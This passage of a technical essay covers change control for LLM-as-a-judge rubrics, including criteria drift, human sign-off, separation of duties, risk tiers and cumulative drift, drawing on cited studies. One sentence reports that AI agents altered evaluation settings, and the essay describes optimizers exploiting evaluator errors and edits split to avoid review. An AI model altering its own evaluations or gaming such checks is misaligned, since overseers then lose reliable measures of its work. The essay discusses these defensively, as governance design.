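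Suppose the refund shop's suite has 200 answers that staff labelled flawed, and the old judge catches 170 of them, or 85%. Someone rewords check 2, and the new judge passes ten answers that the old one failed. The share of flawed answers caught falls to 80%, so a gate that allows a 2-point loss blocks the edit. The gate has prevented harm if those ten answers promise refunds that the policy forbids, but if they offer goodwill vouchers, which the shop has just decided to allow, it has blocked an edit that works as intended. The measured rates are the same either way. Sorting the changed verdicts by topic would show that they all concern vouchers, but someone still has to decide whether the shop wants to offer them.

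The opposite mistake is harder to notice. If no labelled answer mentions a voucher, an edit that allows vouchers changes no verdicts in the suite, so the gate accepts a new refund policy that nobody at the shop has approved.

### When people change their minds

The argument matters only if people's standards change after they have labelled the cases. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners build automatic checks for a model that picked out names and other entities from tweets. The practitioners used EvalGen, which suggests criteria, writes several versions of each check and keeps the version that best matches the user's grades.

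Five of the nine participants changed their criteria while grading. They wanted new criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing ones. For example, two of them started by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both decided it was enough for most of the entities to be proper nouns. A test suite built from their early grades would have enforced a rule they no longer believed in.

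Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs helps them work out the criteria. They doubt that participants would have settled on fixed criteria with more time, because participants were adapting their criteria to whatever the model produced. The study had nine participants in sessions of about an hour, so it can't establish that more time wouldn't have helped. It does show that people can revise a standard for good reasons that no one could have inferred from existing labels.

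People also give the same work different grades for no good reason. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers rated a set of research ideas twice, typically about three weeks apart. One idea appeared both times, and the researchers weren't told to expect it. Their ratings of that idea had a consistency of only 0.59, where 1 means identical ratings. On a scale from 0 to 10, one person's rating had to change by about 4.4 points to clearly exceed ordinary noise.

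The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points, but the 95% interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so the group's standard may not have moved at all. The weight researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity also stayed stable. Zhang and colleagues then tuned an LLM evaluator to the first ratings and used it to choose ideas for the second round. The apparent improvement disappeared once they corrected for the change in each person's rating of the repeated idea. That correction is noisy because it depends on a single idea per person, but it still gives a reason not to treat one round of labels as permanently correct.

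If the person who signs off passes an answer that staff once labelled flawed, they may have found a better standard or may just have graded differently that day. To find out which, the shop can ask them to write down the new rule and apply it to several other answers. A rule that a colleague can also apply is much better evidence of a changed standard than one changed grade.

### Does review only repeat the tests?

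A sceptic could argue that most human review is slow, unreliable testing. Engineers at Dropbox found that changing one word in an instruction could make citations in their AI assistant, Dash, much less accurate. *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* (Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia, 2025) concludes that "Formal gates, not human eyeballs, became the only reliable safety net." DORA's surveys found no link between outside approval and fewer failed changes. Wahi's prompt patches often lowered the pass rate even after a reviewing model had accepted them.

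A reviewer may learn less about a judge's behavior from reading a rubric's new wording than the author expects. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested whether judges follow their rubrics, using 1,000 medical conversations. The researchers kept each conversation and response fixed but reversed the rubric's meaning, which should have reversed the judge's verdict. The verdict reversed for only 16.8% of the pairs with Gemma's responses and 32.2% of those with LLaMA's. A small model wrote the reversed rubrics, and they were checked by hand only qualitatively, so faulty reversals may explain some of the failures. Even so, a reviewer shouldn't assume that a judge will follow its new rubric.

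Human review adds little when a test can measure the result, such as whether new wording lowers the pass rate. Dropbox used it alongside automated tests, for a different purpose. Each proposed code change triggered about 150 test queries, which automated scorers graded in under ten minutes. For each release, engineers also read 5–10% of the regression suite themselves. When they disagreed with the automated result, they traced the cause to a prompt bug or a model hallucination. If a problem kept recurring, they rewrote the prompt or made the scoring more detailed. Every few weeks, they also labelled a sample of outputs by hand to check whether the judges still agreed with people.

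Kulkarni and colleagues don't report how many problems this reading found, but its chance of finding errors can be estimated. If the refund shop's suite had 400 answers, reading 5–10% of them would mean reading 20 to 40. If the judge is wrong on 5% of answers, a random sample of 20 would include at least one error 64% of the time, and a sample of 40 would do so 87% of the time. If the judge is wrong on only 1%, the chances fall to 18% and 33%. Random reading is therefore a reasonable way to find common faults but not rare ones.

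### The Netflix lifecycle

Netflix has published the most complete account of how tests and human review can work together on a judge. In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe judges that check short messages explaining why Netflix recommends a title. One message describes a film as a heartfelt holiday romance, much like another film the member has watched. The system produced hundreds of thousands of these messages a week, too many for people to read.

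Netflix's writing experts defined a good explanation, then wrote guidelines for the people who label examples. These guidelines were also the judges' first rubrics. By the start of the online experiments, the team had about 900 labelled explanations, and a little over half were failures. The system generated some before the team fully connected it to the live service, experts wrote some difficult cases by hand, and a model generated some borderline cases on request. When raters failed an explanation, they wrote down why.

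Each of three essential criteria has its own judge, which returns a verdict and a reason. To improve a rubric, a model rewrites it based on the judge's mistakes. These include wrong verdicts and cases where the judge correctly failed an explanation but gave a different reason from the human rater's. Another model compares the reasons, and its comparisons matched those of trained raters on 98.6% of 300 pairs.

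The judge's reasons matter because Netflix sends them to the model that writes the explanations. If a person failed an explanation for a misleading comparison but the judge failed it for its tone, the writing model would fix the tone and leave the comparison unchanged. After three failed revisions, the system drops the explanation. On one criterion, tuning the judge on verdicts alone made it worse in every round, so the team would have kept roughly the original rubric. Tuning on reasons as well improved the judge. On the second criterion, tuning on both led the judge to catch more bad explanations but also reject more good ones. On the third, the original rubric left little room to improve.

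People also decided that, in the score that picks the best rubric, catching bad explanations should count three times as much as passing good ones. They chose this because a bad explanation can damage a member's trust, while a missing one only wastes an opportunity. No set of labels could have supplied that weighting, so anyone who changes it needs to justify the change to a person.

#### Comparing the judge with its raters

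During the experiments, people rated about 300 explanations a week. The sample included explanations that the system had served at once, served after revision or dropped, with extra weight on newer titles. At least three raters reviewed each explanation, and the majority label counted as correct. The team then scored the judge and each rater against the majority labels. For any measure $M$, such as the share of bad explanations caught, the judge $J$ must satisfy

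$$M(J) \ge \text{mean}(M(H)) - 2\,\text{sd}(M(H))$$

where $M(H)$ is the set of the raters' own scores and sd is their standard deviation. The judge may therefore score no more than two standard deviations below the average rater. In this invented example, three raters catch the following shares of bad explanations:

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Average | Standard deviation | Judge's minimum |
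|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 94% | 90% | 86% | 90% | 4 points | 82% |
| Difficult week | 92% | 82% | 72% | 82% | 10 points | 62% |

A judge that caught 78% would trigger an alert in the ordinary week but not in the difficult one. Kong and colleagues intended this, so that the judge isn't penalized for cases that people also find hard.

The rule has some weaknesses with so few raters. If all three scored 90%, the standard deviation would be zero, and a judge at 89% would trigger an alert. If one rater had a very bad week, the minimum would drop enough for a poor judge to pass. Each rater's vote also helps decide the majority label, which raises the raters' scores and puts the judge at a slight disadvantage. A team that copies the rule should probably add a fixed score below which the judge always triggers an alert.

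#### What the weekly review found

An alert starts another round of automated tuning. The new rubric then waits for manual review, and the team keeps the old one so that it can switch back. According to FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a Japanese account of Netflix's blog post, the person responsible reads the changes before approving them.

During the five-week online test, the judge stayed above the minimum on every measure every week, including on new titles, so no alert triggered a new round of tuning. Kong and colleagues say they have tested that response only offline. The manual gate for such rubrics is therefore also untested in live use, so the case isn't evidence that reviewers will catch a bad automated rewrite.

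The weekly reading was more productive. Raters repeatedly found problems that the agreement measures missed:

- Some borderline explanations passed or failed depending on how confidently the writing model had phrased them.
- Comparisons between stand-up specials relied on shared tags, although the shows came from very different cultural settings.
- Some explanations met every essential criterion but were still confusing or oddly framed.

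FORSMILE adds that a single vague adjective, such as "exciting", could be enough to satisfy a criterion.

Agreement measures can easily miss such problems because the raters and the judge work from the same guidelines. If the guidelines permit a vague adjective, both will pass it and agreement will be perfect. When a problem recurs, Netflix's experts revise the guidelines, and the team retunes the judges to match. FORSMILE reports that the team sometimes changed a product rule instead, which an optimizer that can only edit rubrics could not do. For example, the team stopped using certain kinds of title for comparisons.

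Revising the guidelines updates the instructions for people and judges together, but staff still have to relabel the affected cases.

Kong and colleagues do not say how many problems the human review found, and they had no comparison group that saw unreviewed explanations. Their online test compared members who saw explanations with members who saw none. Viewing of unfamiliar titles rose by 0.2%, and sessions in which members found something to play rose by 0.3%. These results suggest the explanations were useful, but they can't show how much the review contributed.

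### What people change in a rubric

In a Google study, *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) had a model write a rubric for each of 50 software bugs, for judging whether a proposed fix was valid. One developer edited each rubric and recorded the reasons, and another checked the edited rubric and the reasons.

The developers changed 44 of the 50 rubrics. They deleted material from 39, reworded 14 and added something to only 3. In 31 rubrics they removed requirements that a correct fix didn't need, such as extra tests or comments. In 10 they loosened requirements that only the original fix could meet. Models that review rubrics without labels tend to add requirements instead.

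The team then tested the judge on 115 fixes. With the edited rubrics, it accepted 93% of the valid fixes, up from 66%, and its agreement with human labels (kappa) rose from 0.38 to 0.57. The edits made the judge more lenient, mostly toward valid fixes it had wrongly rejected. The reported rates imply that it accepted about 12 more valid fixes and 3 more invalid ones.

These figures probably overstate the benefit. The people who labelled the 115 fixes used the edited rubrics, which gave the judge an advantage when it used the same rubrics. If an editor had wrongly deleted a requirement, the labels and the judge would both have ignored it. The high proportion of deletions is more informative because it doesn't depend on the labels.

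### Who approves changes to an AI laboratory's principles?

Some judges grade AI models against a lab's written principles for how its models should behave. OpenAI publishes its principles in the Model Spec, which it uses in training and evaluation. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, and a broad group from different departments approves the final version. Proposals come from public feedback, problems that staff notice during testing, changes in safety policy and new products.

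None of these reasons is a test score, although a test may prompt someone to look. The company also publishes a set of tests based on the document, and notes that older models score slightly lower partly because the tests apply newer policies to them. The refund shop would have the same problem if it used its new voucher rule to grade last year's answers.

A broad group of approvers has more kinds of knowledge than one reviewer. But with a group, it's harder to know whom to ask when an approved change turns out badly, so a team that copies the process should still record one person as responsible for each decision.

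OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the latest revision on October 29, 2026, which reorganized the Model Spec around five values. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new texts. He considers them similar in practice but objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little help with hard cases. A test suite built from those examples couldn't expose this weakness, because a model could get every example right and still have no guidance for hard cases.

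Outsiders can make such comparisons because OpenAI keeps the versions available. OpenAI said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it would regularly publish new versions in a public repository, without a blog post for each. A team can keep versions of its judge's principles in an internal repository with almost no effort.

### How human review goes wrong

Reviewers often disagree about what they are approving. In a preliminary part of the Google study, three developers each wrote their own rubrics for five bugs and used those rubrics to assess 52 fixes. Agreement among the developers, measured by kappa, was only 0.31. Each developer then reassessed the fixes with a colleague's rubrics, and kappa between their first and second verdicts ranged from 0.35 to 0.49. Three new people who shared one set of carefully written rubrics reached 0.66.

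Raters made mistakes even with shared rubrics. When Shi and colleagues collected labels for the 115 fixes, the raters disagreed on 34. The most common cause, in 15 cases, was that someone had overlooked a written requirement. Software is better suited than people to checking written requirements, which supports the sceptic's point.

Agreement can take a lot of work even among experts. sysdesign-wiki's *Netflix — Evaluating Netflix Show Synopses with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a separate Netflix project that needed eight rounds of about 50 synopses each before its writers agreed on how to read the rubric. The consultant Hamel Husain recommends a simpler approach, summarized by Willison (2024), in which one expert gives yes-or-no verdicts and explains each. This produces consistent labels with little work, but the team can't tell whether they reflect a shared standard or one person's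 taste. The approach therefore suits a judge used by a small team better than one whose verdicts affect many departments.

People also tend to accept what software suggests. Participants in the EvalGen study usually kept the tool's choice between code and an LLM, even on the rare occasions when it made no sense, such as using an LLM to count words. One participant twice failed an output to stay consistent with earlier grades, without believing the output was bad.

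When the nine reviewed the results for all 100 tweets, only one read every row to see whether the checks had missed anything. The others mostly looked at outputs that a check had failed. A reviewer who does this with the refund judge will find good answers that it wrongly fails, but not forbidden refund promises that it wrongly passes.

None of these studies measured how often people approve a judge edit without examining it. A team can't tell from the approval rate, since a reviewer who approves 40 edits in a row may have received 40 good ones. The team could test this by occasionally submitting a known harmful edit that is blocked from going live and seeing whether the reviewer objects.

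Another LLM can't replace the human reviewer, because models can agree with one another while moving away from human judgment. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, also warns of this. A second model can help find cases for a person to read, but its approval is not evidence that the shop wants the new standard.

### What to show a reviewer

A reviewer who receives only the new wording has to guess its effects, and one who receives only a table of pass rates can't tell whether the changes are desirable. One EvalGen participant asked for a quick view of how a prompt edit changes the verdicts on many outputs. Shi and colleagues similarly suggest letting reviewers try a rubric on a varied set of fixes. For the voucher edit, the shop could prepare the following:

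| Evidence | Example | What the reviewer can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new wording, with the author's reason | "Vouchers up to $10 are now acceptable" | Whether the edit corrects a mistake or changes the standard |
| Changed verdicts in both directions, with the judge's reasons | 12 answers newly pass and 2 newly fail | Whether the edit affects anything besides vouchers |
| A sample of answers that both judges pass | 20 recent answers | Whether both versions miss the same problem |
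| Separate rates for good, flawed and severe cases | No newly missed severe case | Whether the losses are acceptable |
| Labels that the new standard would make wrong | 10 answers that offer vouchers | What staff have to relabel |
| Uses of the verdicts, and the version to restore | Release checks; version 14 | Who needs to know, and how to undo the change |

The reviewer should spend most of their time on the changed verdicts. In this example there are only 14, so the reviewer can read them all. If 12 answers newly pass but only 10 offer vouchers, the reviewer should read the other two first. Reading the sample of answers that both judges pass corrects for the habit of reading only failures.

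The reviewer should first grade the 14 answers without seeing either judge's verdict or the author's recommendation, which should reduce the temptation to go along with them. The two EvalGen participants who graded some outputs before choosing criteria found it very useful, and another said the tool should make everyone look at 20 outputs first. None of these studies tested whether grading first leads to better approvals, but it takes only a few minutes.

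The reviewer should then record the decision and the reason for it in a sentence or two, so that a later reader can tell which labels the decision made obsolete. For example, the reviewer could write "Approved because the shop now offers vouchers" rather than "Looks good".

### Separating duties

*Separation of duties* means that no one person can complete every step of a change. Suppose the refund chatbot's developer rewords check 2, relabels the ten answers that the suite now reports as errors, and approves the edit. The tests pass and the log contains a sign-off, but nobody else has considered whether the answers are acceptable. Since a suite measures agreement with its labels, anyone who can change both the judge and the labels can make almost any edit pass.

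The shop should therefore have one person propose the edit and another, with no stake in the chatbot's pass rate, approve it. The proposer shouldn't be able to change the labels or the gate's settings. Enforcing these limits through access permissions is safer than relying on people to remember them. In 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its AI agents had altered evaluation settings, so the permissions must cover AI agents as well as staff.

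Using several models does not provide the same protection as human sign-off. At Netflix, the judge and the model that checks its reasons belong to the same family, and Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the two models' errors are probably correlated. They checked the second model against human raters, which limits this problem but does not remove it.

Even a small team can separate the main duties. In the Google study, two developers were enough for each rubric. At the refund shop, the support manager could propose the voucher edit, and a colleague who knows the refund policy could grade the changed answers and approve or refuse the edit. If the edit also changes the policy, whoever is responsible for refunds has to agree too, because the manager and the colleague may not have the authority to give away the shop's money.

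## How should a proposed change be assigned to a risk tier?

No accepted standard sorts changes to LLM judges into risk tiers. The closest published schemes either sort judges by how people use them or sort changes that AI agents make to software and to their own instructions. None fits changes to judges without modification, but each has useful parts.

### Schemes for judges

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 49 studies of LLM judges in healthcare. None checked whether a judge's performance stayed stable over time, and only one described a judge in production. In response, the researchers proposed MedJUDGE, which places each judge in one of three tiers according to the harm a wrong verdict could do to patients.

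| | Tier A: low risk | Tier B: moderate risk | Tier C: high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical use | Research and teaching | Checking clinical notes that a clinician will verify | Triage or medication alerts |
| Error limit for the whole system | Below 30% | Below 10% | Below 5% |
| Expert validation | Evaluators at one site | Specialists at several sites | Subspecialists at several institutions, with replication |
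| Monitoring | Lock the model version and log dates | Recalibrate every quarter | Monitor continuously, with fixed test cases |
| Documents | Model card | Validation package | Audit trail and early contact with the FDA |

Some requirements apply in every tier. A judge's scores should vary by less than 5% when the team reorders the material or changes the scoring scale, and their correlation with answer length should be below 0.2. Li and colleagues also recommend locking the model version and running the full validation suite on any update before release. After release, a deviation of more than 5% on the fixed cases should trigger an alert, and the team should formally review the judge if people override more than 15% of its verdicts.

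Li and colleagues present these numbers as starting points that still need testing. They based the 30% limit on how often physicians disagree with one another. Their example of a system that exceeds it has three judges in sequence, each wrong on 15% of discharge summaries. If the errors are independent, the share of summaries with at least one error is

$$1 - (1 - 0.15)^3 = 0.39$$

According to the text, correlated errors make this worse, but its formula lowers the result to 0.19 at a correlation of 0.6. The formula is right, because errors that fall on the same summaries affect fewer summaries in total. Whether a system meets the limit can therefore depend on the assumed correlation, so a team should measure the whole system's error rate instead of calculating it.

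MedJUDGE's main weakness for change control is that its tiers depend only on how the judge is used. Full revalidation is reasonable when a medication-alert judge gets a new model, but MedJUDGE would also require it for a corrected typo.

The *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) describes a different arrangement at Taobao, a Chinese shopping platform whose recommendation system uses LLM judges to filter training data and evaluate outputs. A fixed judge gradually goes out of date because shoppers' habits, the products on sale and the company's criteria change. During major version updates, experts label recent outputs and the team compares the judge's verdicts with those labels. If the judge has become substantially worse, the team fine-tunes it on the new labels.

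Taobao calls this *milestone-based human supervision*. It guarantees fresh human labels when old ones are most likely to mislead. But the report doesn't define "major update" or "substantial decline", and it doesn't describe any human checks on changes between milestones.

### Schemes for AI agents

Three schemes from 2026 cover agents that write code or revise themselves. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) sorts coding tasks at regulated firms by four factors: whether regulators require human oversight of the function, how directly the code affects customers, whether the firm can undo the change without harming customers, and how sensitive the data is. For the riskiest tasks, a person approves the plan and later the release. For most other code that affects customers, a person approves only the release. Internal tools need no approval.

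Kang intends uncertain cases to go to the strictest tier, but the published procedure doesn't always put them there. It stops at the first rule that applies, and the rule for customer-facing code comes before the rule for uncertainty. Customer-facing code that might also affect loan approvals would therefore get the middle tier. A safer procedure checks every rule and assigns the strictest resulting tier.

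Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, let an agent's change go live without a person's approval only if the platform has kept the old version and has measured how well its automated verifier agrees with a trusted one. On their platform, prompt edits can go live unattended, while changes to model weights need sign-off. Letting prompt edits through unattended would be too permissive for a judge, because its prompt contains the standard it applies. The shop could easily undo an edit that allows vouchers, but someone would still need to decide whether to offer them.

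In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) suggests assigning a change a low, medium or high risk tier before evaluating it. The tier determines how widely the team first releases the change, who approves it and who can reverse it. The team must set any stricter test limits in advance, so nobody can relax them after seeing the results. Lonkar supports the proposal with mathematics and a simulation, but has not tried it on a real agent.

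### A four-tier scheme for judges

The scheme below combines these proposals with the experiments on judges. Nobody has tested it as a whole. It sorts changes first by what they do to the standard, then by how the verdicts are used.

| Tier | Examples | Required evidence | Approver | Rollback rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cannot affect verdicts | Rename a chart, add logging | Identical model inputs and settings on stored cases, and identical verdicts from stored replies | Automatic check | Restore the old version at any time |
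| 2. Meant to preserve the standard | Clarify wording, swap an example for one with the same grade | No unacceptable loss on good or flawed cases, no newly missed severe case, few changed verdicts | Test suite | Restore the stored version automatically after an alarm |
| 3. Changes how the judge applies the standard | New model, pass mark, aggregator or input | Tier 2 tests, plus both judges' verdicts on recent live cases | Reviewer with no stake in the result | Keep the old judge available, and review decisions made with the new one if it fails |
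| 4. Changes the standard | New principle, new definition of a severe failure | Written reason, updated labels, and Tier 3 evidence using those labels | Owner of the standard | Restore the judge, rubric and labels together, with the owner's agreement |

Tier 1 is deliberately narrow. The team runs stored cases through the new code and checks, character by character, whether the text it would send to the model has changed. It then feeds stored replies through the parser and aggregator. Neither step requires model calls. Even one extra space in the prompt moves the change to Tier 2. This strictness is justified because even the order of the questions can matter. *Who judges the judges?* (2026), which describes a system for monitoring compliance with European rules, found that reordering a judge's questions reduced agreement by up to 25 percentage points.

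A judge's input can also change when nobody edits the judge. The *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) reruns a frozen test suite whenever the model, the prompt templates, the ranking of retrieved documents or a large part of the document collection changes. The refund judge receives the refund policy as input, so a new edition of the policy should be assigned to a risk tier too.

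Some types of change can fall into either Tier 3 or Tier 4, depending on their purpose. If the shop lowers the pass mark because a new model scores everything a point lower, it is trying to keep the same standard. If it lowers the mark because it is willing to accept worse answers, the owner of the standard has to agree. A new check can also fall into either tier. "Does the answer give the refund period in days?" may only spell out an existing principle, whereas "Does the answer apologise?" adds a requirement.

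Quick rollback depends on how the team stores its versions. Langfuse's *Prompt CI/CD*, a guide to the company's prompt-management product, describes a label named "production" that points to the prompt version in use. Moving the label back restores the old prompt, and running applications pick it up within about a minute. The product had no built-in approval process as of July 2026, but some plans let a team restrict who can move the label. Moving a label can't bring back a model that the vendor has retired, so Tier 3 changes need a separate rollback plan.

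### What raises a tier

Five factors can move a change from Tier 2 to Tier 3. They should not move it to Tier 4, because the person who owns the refund policy may know nothing about testing judges. If a change is already in Tier 3, the same factors mean it needs more evidence, such as a longer comparison or more labelled cases.

The first factor is how people use the verdicts. An edit to a judge that feeds a dashboard may need only tests, while the same edit should go to a reviewer if the judge is used for live filtering or training. Commey advises against using an LLM judge as the final certifier for high-stakes decisions. Before recalibrating MagicSchool's judges, Rohlfs and colleagues wrote down the decision each one was meant to support. A team that keeps such a record can notice when someone starts using a dashboard judge to block releases, and can treat the new use as a Tier 3 change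 even if the judge itself hasn't changed.

Errors that the team can't reverse also justify a higher tier. Wang and Qi tested prompt changes on an agent that handled simulated airline customers. Restoring the saved prompt brought back the original behavior, within ordinary noise. When they instead undid the changes with newly written edits, tasks matched their original outcomes 16 percentage points less often than noise alone would explain. While the changes were live, they altered 17% of outcomes beyond normal variation, and even a perfect rollback came too late for those tasks. For a judge, the equivalent would be answers it wrongly blocked or passed before the team restored the old version.

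A change that loosens the judge needs extra care because people rarely complain about flawed outputs that pass. It should go to a reviewer unless the test suite contains flawed cases that test the loosened part and the new judge still catches them all.

Changes proposed by an automated optimizer also call for caution, because an optimizer can try many edits and keep whichever ones benefit from the evaluator's mistakes. Lonkar simulated 3,000 campaigns of ten proposed changes, about half of them harmful. In one condition, the evaluator overrated every change by enough to make the harmful ones look useful. A gate that relied on its scores accepted at least one harmful change in 2,997 campaigns. A gate that first measured the evaluator's error on separate cases accepted none. Lonkar made the error large by design, so the simulation can't show how often real evaluators are this misleading. Asgari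 and colleagues recommend letting unattended rubric revision delete or merge checks, but never add or tighten them.

The last factor is whether the test suite covers the affected cases. Wang and Qi found a gate on their own platform that was supposed to penalize unbalanced training data. It returned a score of 0.250 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the data was, and reported no error. They recommend testing a gate by removing the property it is supposed to measure and checking that its score changes.

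A team can test its suite in a similar way. Before rewording check 2 of the refund rubric, the shop recalculates the suite's results from stored replies with check 2 left out. If the results barely change, the suite doesn't adequately test whether the judge enforces check 2, so its results can't justify approving new wording. The shop should then send the edit to a reviewer and record the missing cases so that someone can label them before the next edit.

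### Reclassifying a change by its measured effect

The type of a change gives only a rough idea of its effect. Replacing the model, for example, can change few verdicts or many. When Asgari and colleagues regraded reports with two other Claude models, under six versions of their rubrics, only 0.5% to 1.4% of verdicts differed from the default judge's. When Zhang and Yang replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, 33% of research proposals crossed the pass mark. The team should therefore assign a provisional tier and reconsider it after running the tests.

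A simple measure compares the share of verdicts that change between the old judge and the new one with the share that change when the old judge runs twice. Suppose the refund shop rewords check 1 and tests the new judge on 400 labelled answers.

| Comparison | Verdicts that differ | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge, first and second run | 8 | 2.0% |
| Old judge and new judge | 26 | 6.5% |

The rewording changed the verdicts on 26 answers, a rate 4.5 percentage points higher than noise alone would produce. If the shop had set a limit of 3 points, the edit would move to Tier 3 and a reviewer would read those answers. The pass rate would have been a poor trigger, because if 16 of the answers newly pass and 10 newly fail, it rises by only 1.5 points.

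The shop also needs a limit for each kind of question. If 12 of the changed verdicts concern damaged goods and the suite has only 40 such answers, the edit has changed 30% of the verdicts on that topic. That would warrant human review even if no other verdicts had changed. When a result is close to a limit, the shop should use a larger sample, as Zhang and Yang advise for their audit of new models.

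This rule will sometimes send a good edit to a reviewer, since correcting 20 wrong verdicts means changing 20 verdicts. The delay is usually small, because the reviewer has only a short list to read and can quickly see whether the changes are improvements.

A measured effect should raise a change's tier but never lower it. If no verdict changes, the test suite may lack the relevant cases, as happened with one of Asgari and colleagues' gates. A change to the standard also stays in Tier 4 however few verdicts it affects, because the shop is still adopting a new policy. Similarly, in Kang's scheme, a task moves to a stricter tier immediately after an anomaly, but to a looser one only after a long clean record and with the compliance department's approval.

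### Four proposals

The shop wants to present the five checks in its prompt as a table instead of a list. Because this changes the text sent to the model, the edit fails the Tier 1 check and starts in Tier 2. On the suite, 9 of 400 verdicts differ between the old and new prompts, compared with 8 between two runs of the old one. The other tests pass, and the gate approves the edit.

If the shop instead turned the checks into a paragraph and asked for one overall verdict, the edit would start in Tier 3. It would in effect replace the aggregator, as it did when Asgari and colleagues tried it on RAGTruth.

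A developer proposes removing check 4, which asks whether the answer tells the customer what to do next, because it seems to duplicate check 5. If the two overlap, the deletion preserves the standard and belongs in Tier 2. The shop can test this using stored replies. Nine labelled answers fail only check 4, and staff labelled seven of them as flawed, all of which would pass if the check were removed.

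The gate blocks the deletion because the check is not redundant. It could have approved the deletion if other checks had also failed those seven answers. The developer might reply that customers no longer need to be told the next step, since the app now shows it. That is a different proposal, which makes the seven labels out of date and puts the deletion in Tier 4.

**A new model version** starts in Tier 3 even if the vendor calls it a minor update, because Sunkavalli found that past updates are a poor guide to the next one. The shop runs the anchor audit described earlier, then has the old and new judges score recent live answers. Following Taobao's practice, it also asks staff to label a fresh sample, because most of its existing labels are for answers from last year's chatbot.

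Teams often try to improve the prompt when they change the model. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business AI systems, treats changing both at once as the riskiest case. It recommends testing the new model with the old prompt first and adding prompt changes separately, so that the team knows what caused any difference. If the new model needs a different pass mark, the reviewer should approve the model and the mark together, since they will only be used together.

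The shop has always treated promising a forbidden refund as a severe failure. After complaints, it wants to add the opposite mistake, telling customers they have no right to a refund when the policy gives them one. This change to the definition of harm is Tier 4. The owner of the refund policy first approves the written definition, and staff then find and relabel the affected answers. The team can test whether the judge follows the new definition only after those steps are done.

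When a proposal changes the rubric's meaning, too few changed verdicts would be a warning sign, whereas in the earlier proposals the concern was too many. The judge may keep giving its old verdicts, as often happened in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*. Suppose staff relabel 30 answers as severe failures, and the judge with the new wording catches only 21. The owner's decision still stands, but the judge doesn't yet apply it reliably enough to be used.

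Keeping the old judge would not fully solve the problem, because it applies a definition the shop has rejected. Until the new wording works, people should check the answers in which the chatbot refuses a refund.

### Many small changes that add up

A series of Tier 2 edits can substantially change a judge's verdicts without any of the edits reaching a reviewer. The main remedy is to compare every new version with the last one a person approved, as well as with the version in use. A limit of, say, 3 points of changed verdicts beyond noise should apply to both comparisons. When an edit takes the total past the limit, a reviewer looks at all the changes since the last approval, not only the newest.

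The reviewer then approves a new reference version, which allows drift to start again from there. Lonkar handles this with a *bridge test*, which compares each new reference with the one it replaces and sets a limit on the loss. Let $Q$ be a measure such as the share of flawed answers caught, $\epsilon$ the loss allowed against the current reference, and $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_K$ the losses allowed each time the reference changes. If every test gives the right result, then

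$$Q(\text{current}) \ge Q(\text{original}) - (\epsilon + \rho_1 + \dots + \rho_K)$$

If the shop allows a loss of 2 points each time and has replaced its reference three times, the judge could be up to 8 points worse than the original. The shop can set smaller limits, or show the reviewer a comparison with the original version each time it replaces the reference. The losses can be added this way only if the measure and the mix of cases stay the same. When a Tier 4 change alters the labels, the shop has to start a new sequence.

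More proposals also mean more chances for a bad one to pass by luck. Lonkar gives each test a share of a fixed error allowance $\alpha$. With one measure, the $j$-th test receives

$$\frac{6\alpha}{\pi^2 j^2}$$

These shares add up to $\alpha$ however many tests there are, and rejected proposals use up their share too. With an allowance of 5%, the first test gets about 3% and the tenth gets 0.03%. This method is sound but needs a lot of data. In the simulation with an unbiased evaluator, it accepted only 53% of the useful changes, even with 5,000 test cases and 5,000 calibration cases per proposal and measure. A team with a few hundred labelled answers can't meet that standard, so it should rely on the comparison with the approved version and on regular human review.

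Averages can also miss an interaction between edits that affects a few cases. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* tests each new rule an agent adds and also retests all its accumulated rules together on every stored case. The combined rules fail if any case gets worse by a fixed margin, even if others improve. This is a good principle for the severe-case set too, but a judge's verdicts are noisy, so a team should rerun a failed case before acting on it.

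### Splitting a change to avoid review

Someone who wants the refund judge to accept vouchers could avoid Tier 4 by making three edits. One changes "promise" to "firm promise" in check 2, another adds an example with a voucher, and the third removes the word "discount". Each looks like a clarification and might change few verdicts.

The shop should allow changes to be split, since testing one change at a time is good practice, but it should classify the parts together. Each proposal should state its purpose, and all open proposals with the same purpose should share the highest tier that any of them needs. The comparison with the last approved version is a backstop, because it measures the three edits together whether or not anyone meant to avoid review. That comparison works only if the suite contains voucher cases, so a person should also read a random sample of Tier 2 edits each month.

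A team must also stop people from skipping classification. It can use the stored hashes to block unapproved edits as well as detect them. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a framework aimed at financial institutions, suspends an agent as soon as its prompt no longer matches the registered hash. A team can do the same for its judge if it has a fallback for live verdicts.

### Tier inflation

Changes can also be assigned to higher tiers than they need. Nobody gets blamed for asking for an extra review, and a rule that sends uncertain cases to a higher tier will send many harmless edits there too. Reviewers who see too many of these may stop reading them carefully. Kang calls this *governance fatigue* and suggests tracking how long reviews take and how often reviewers change something.

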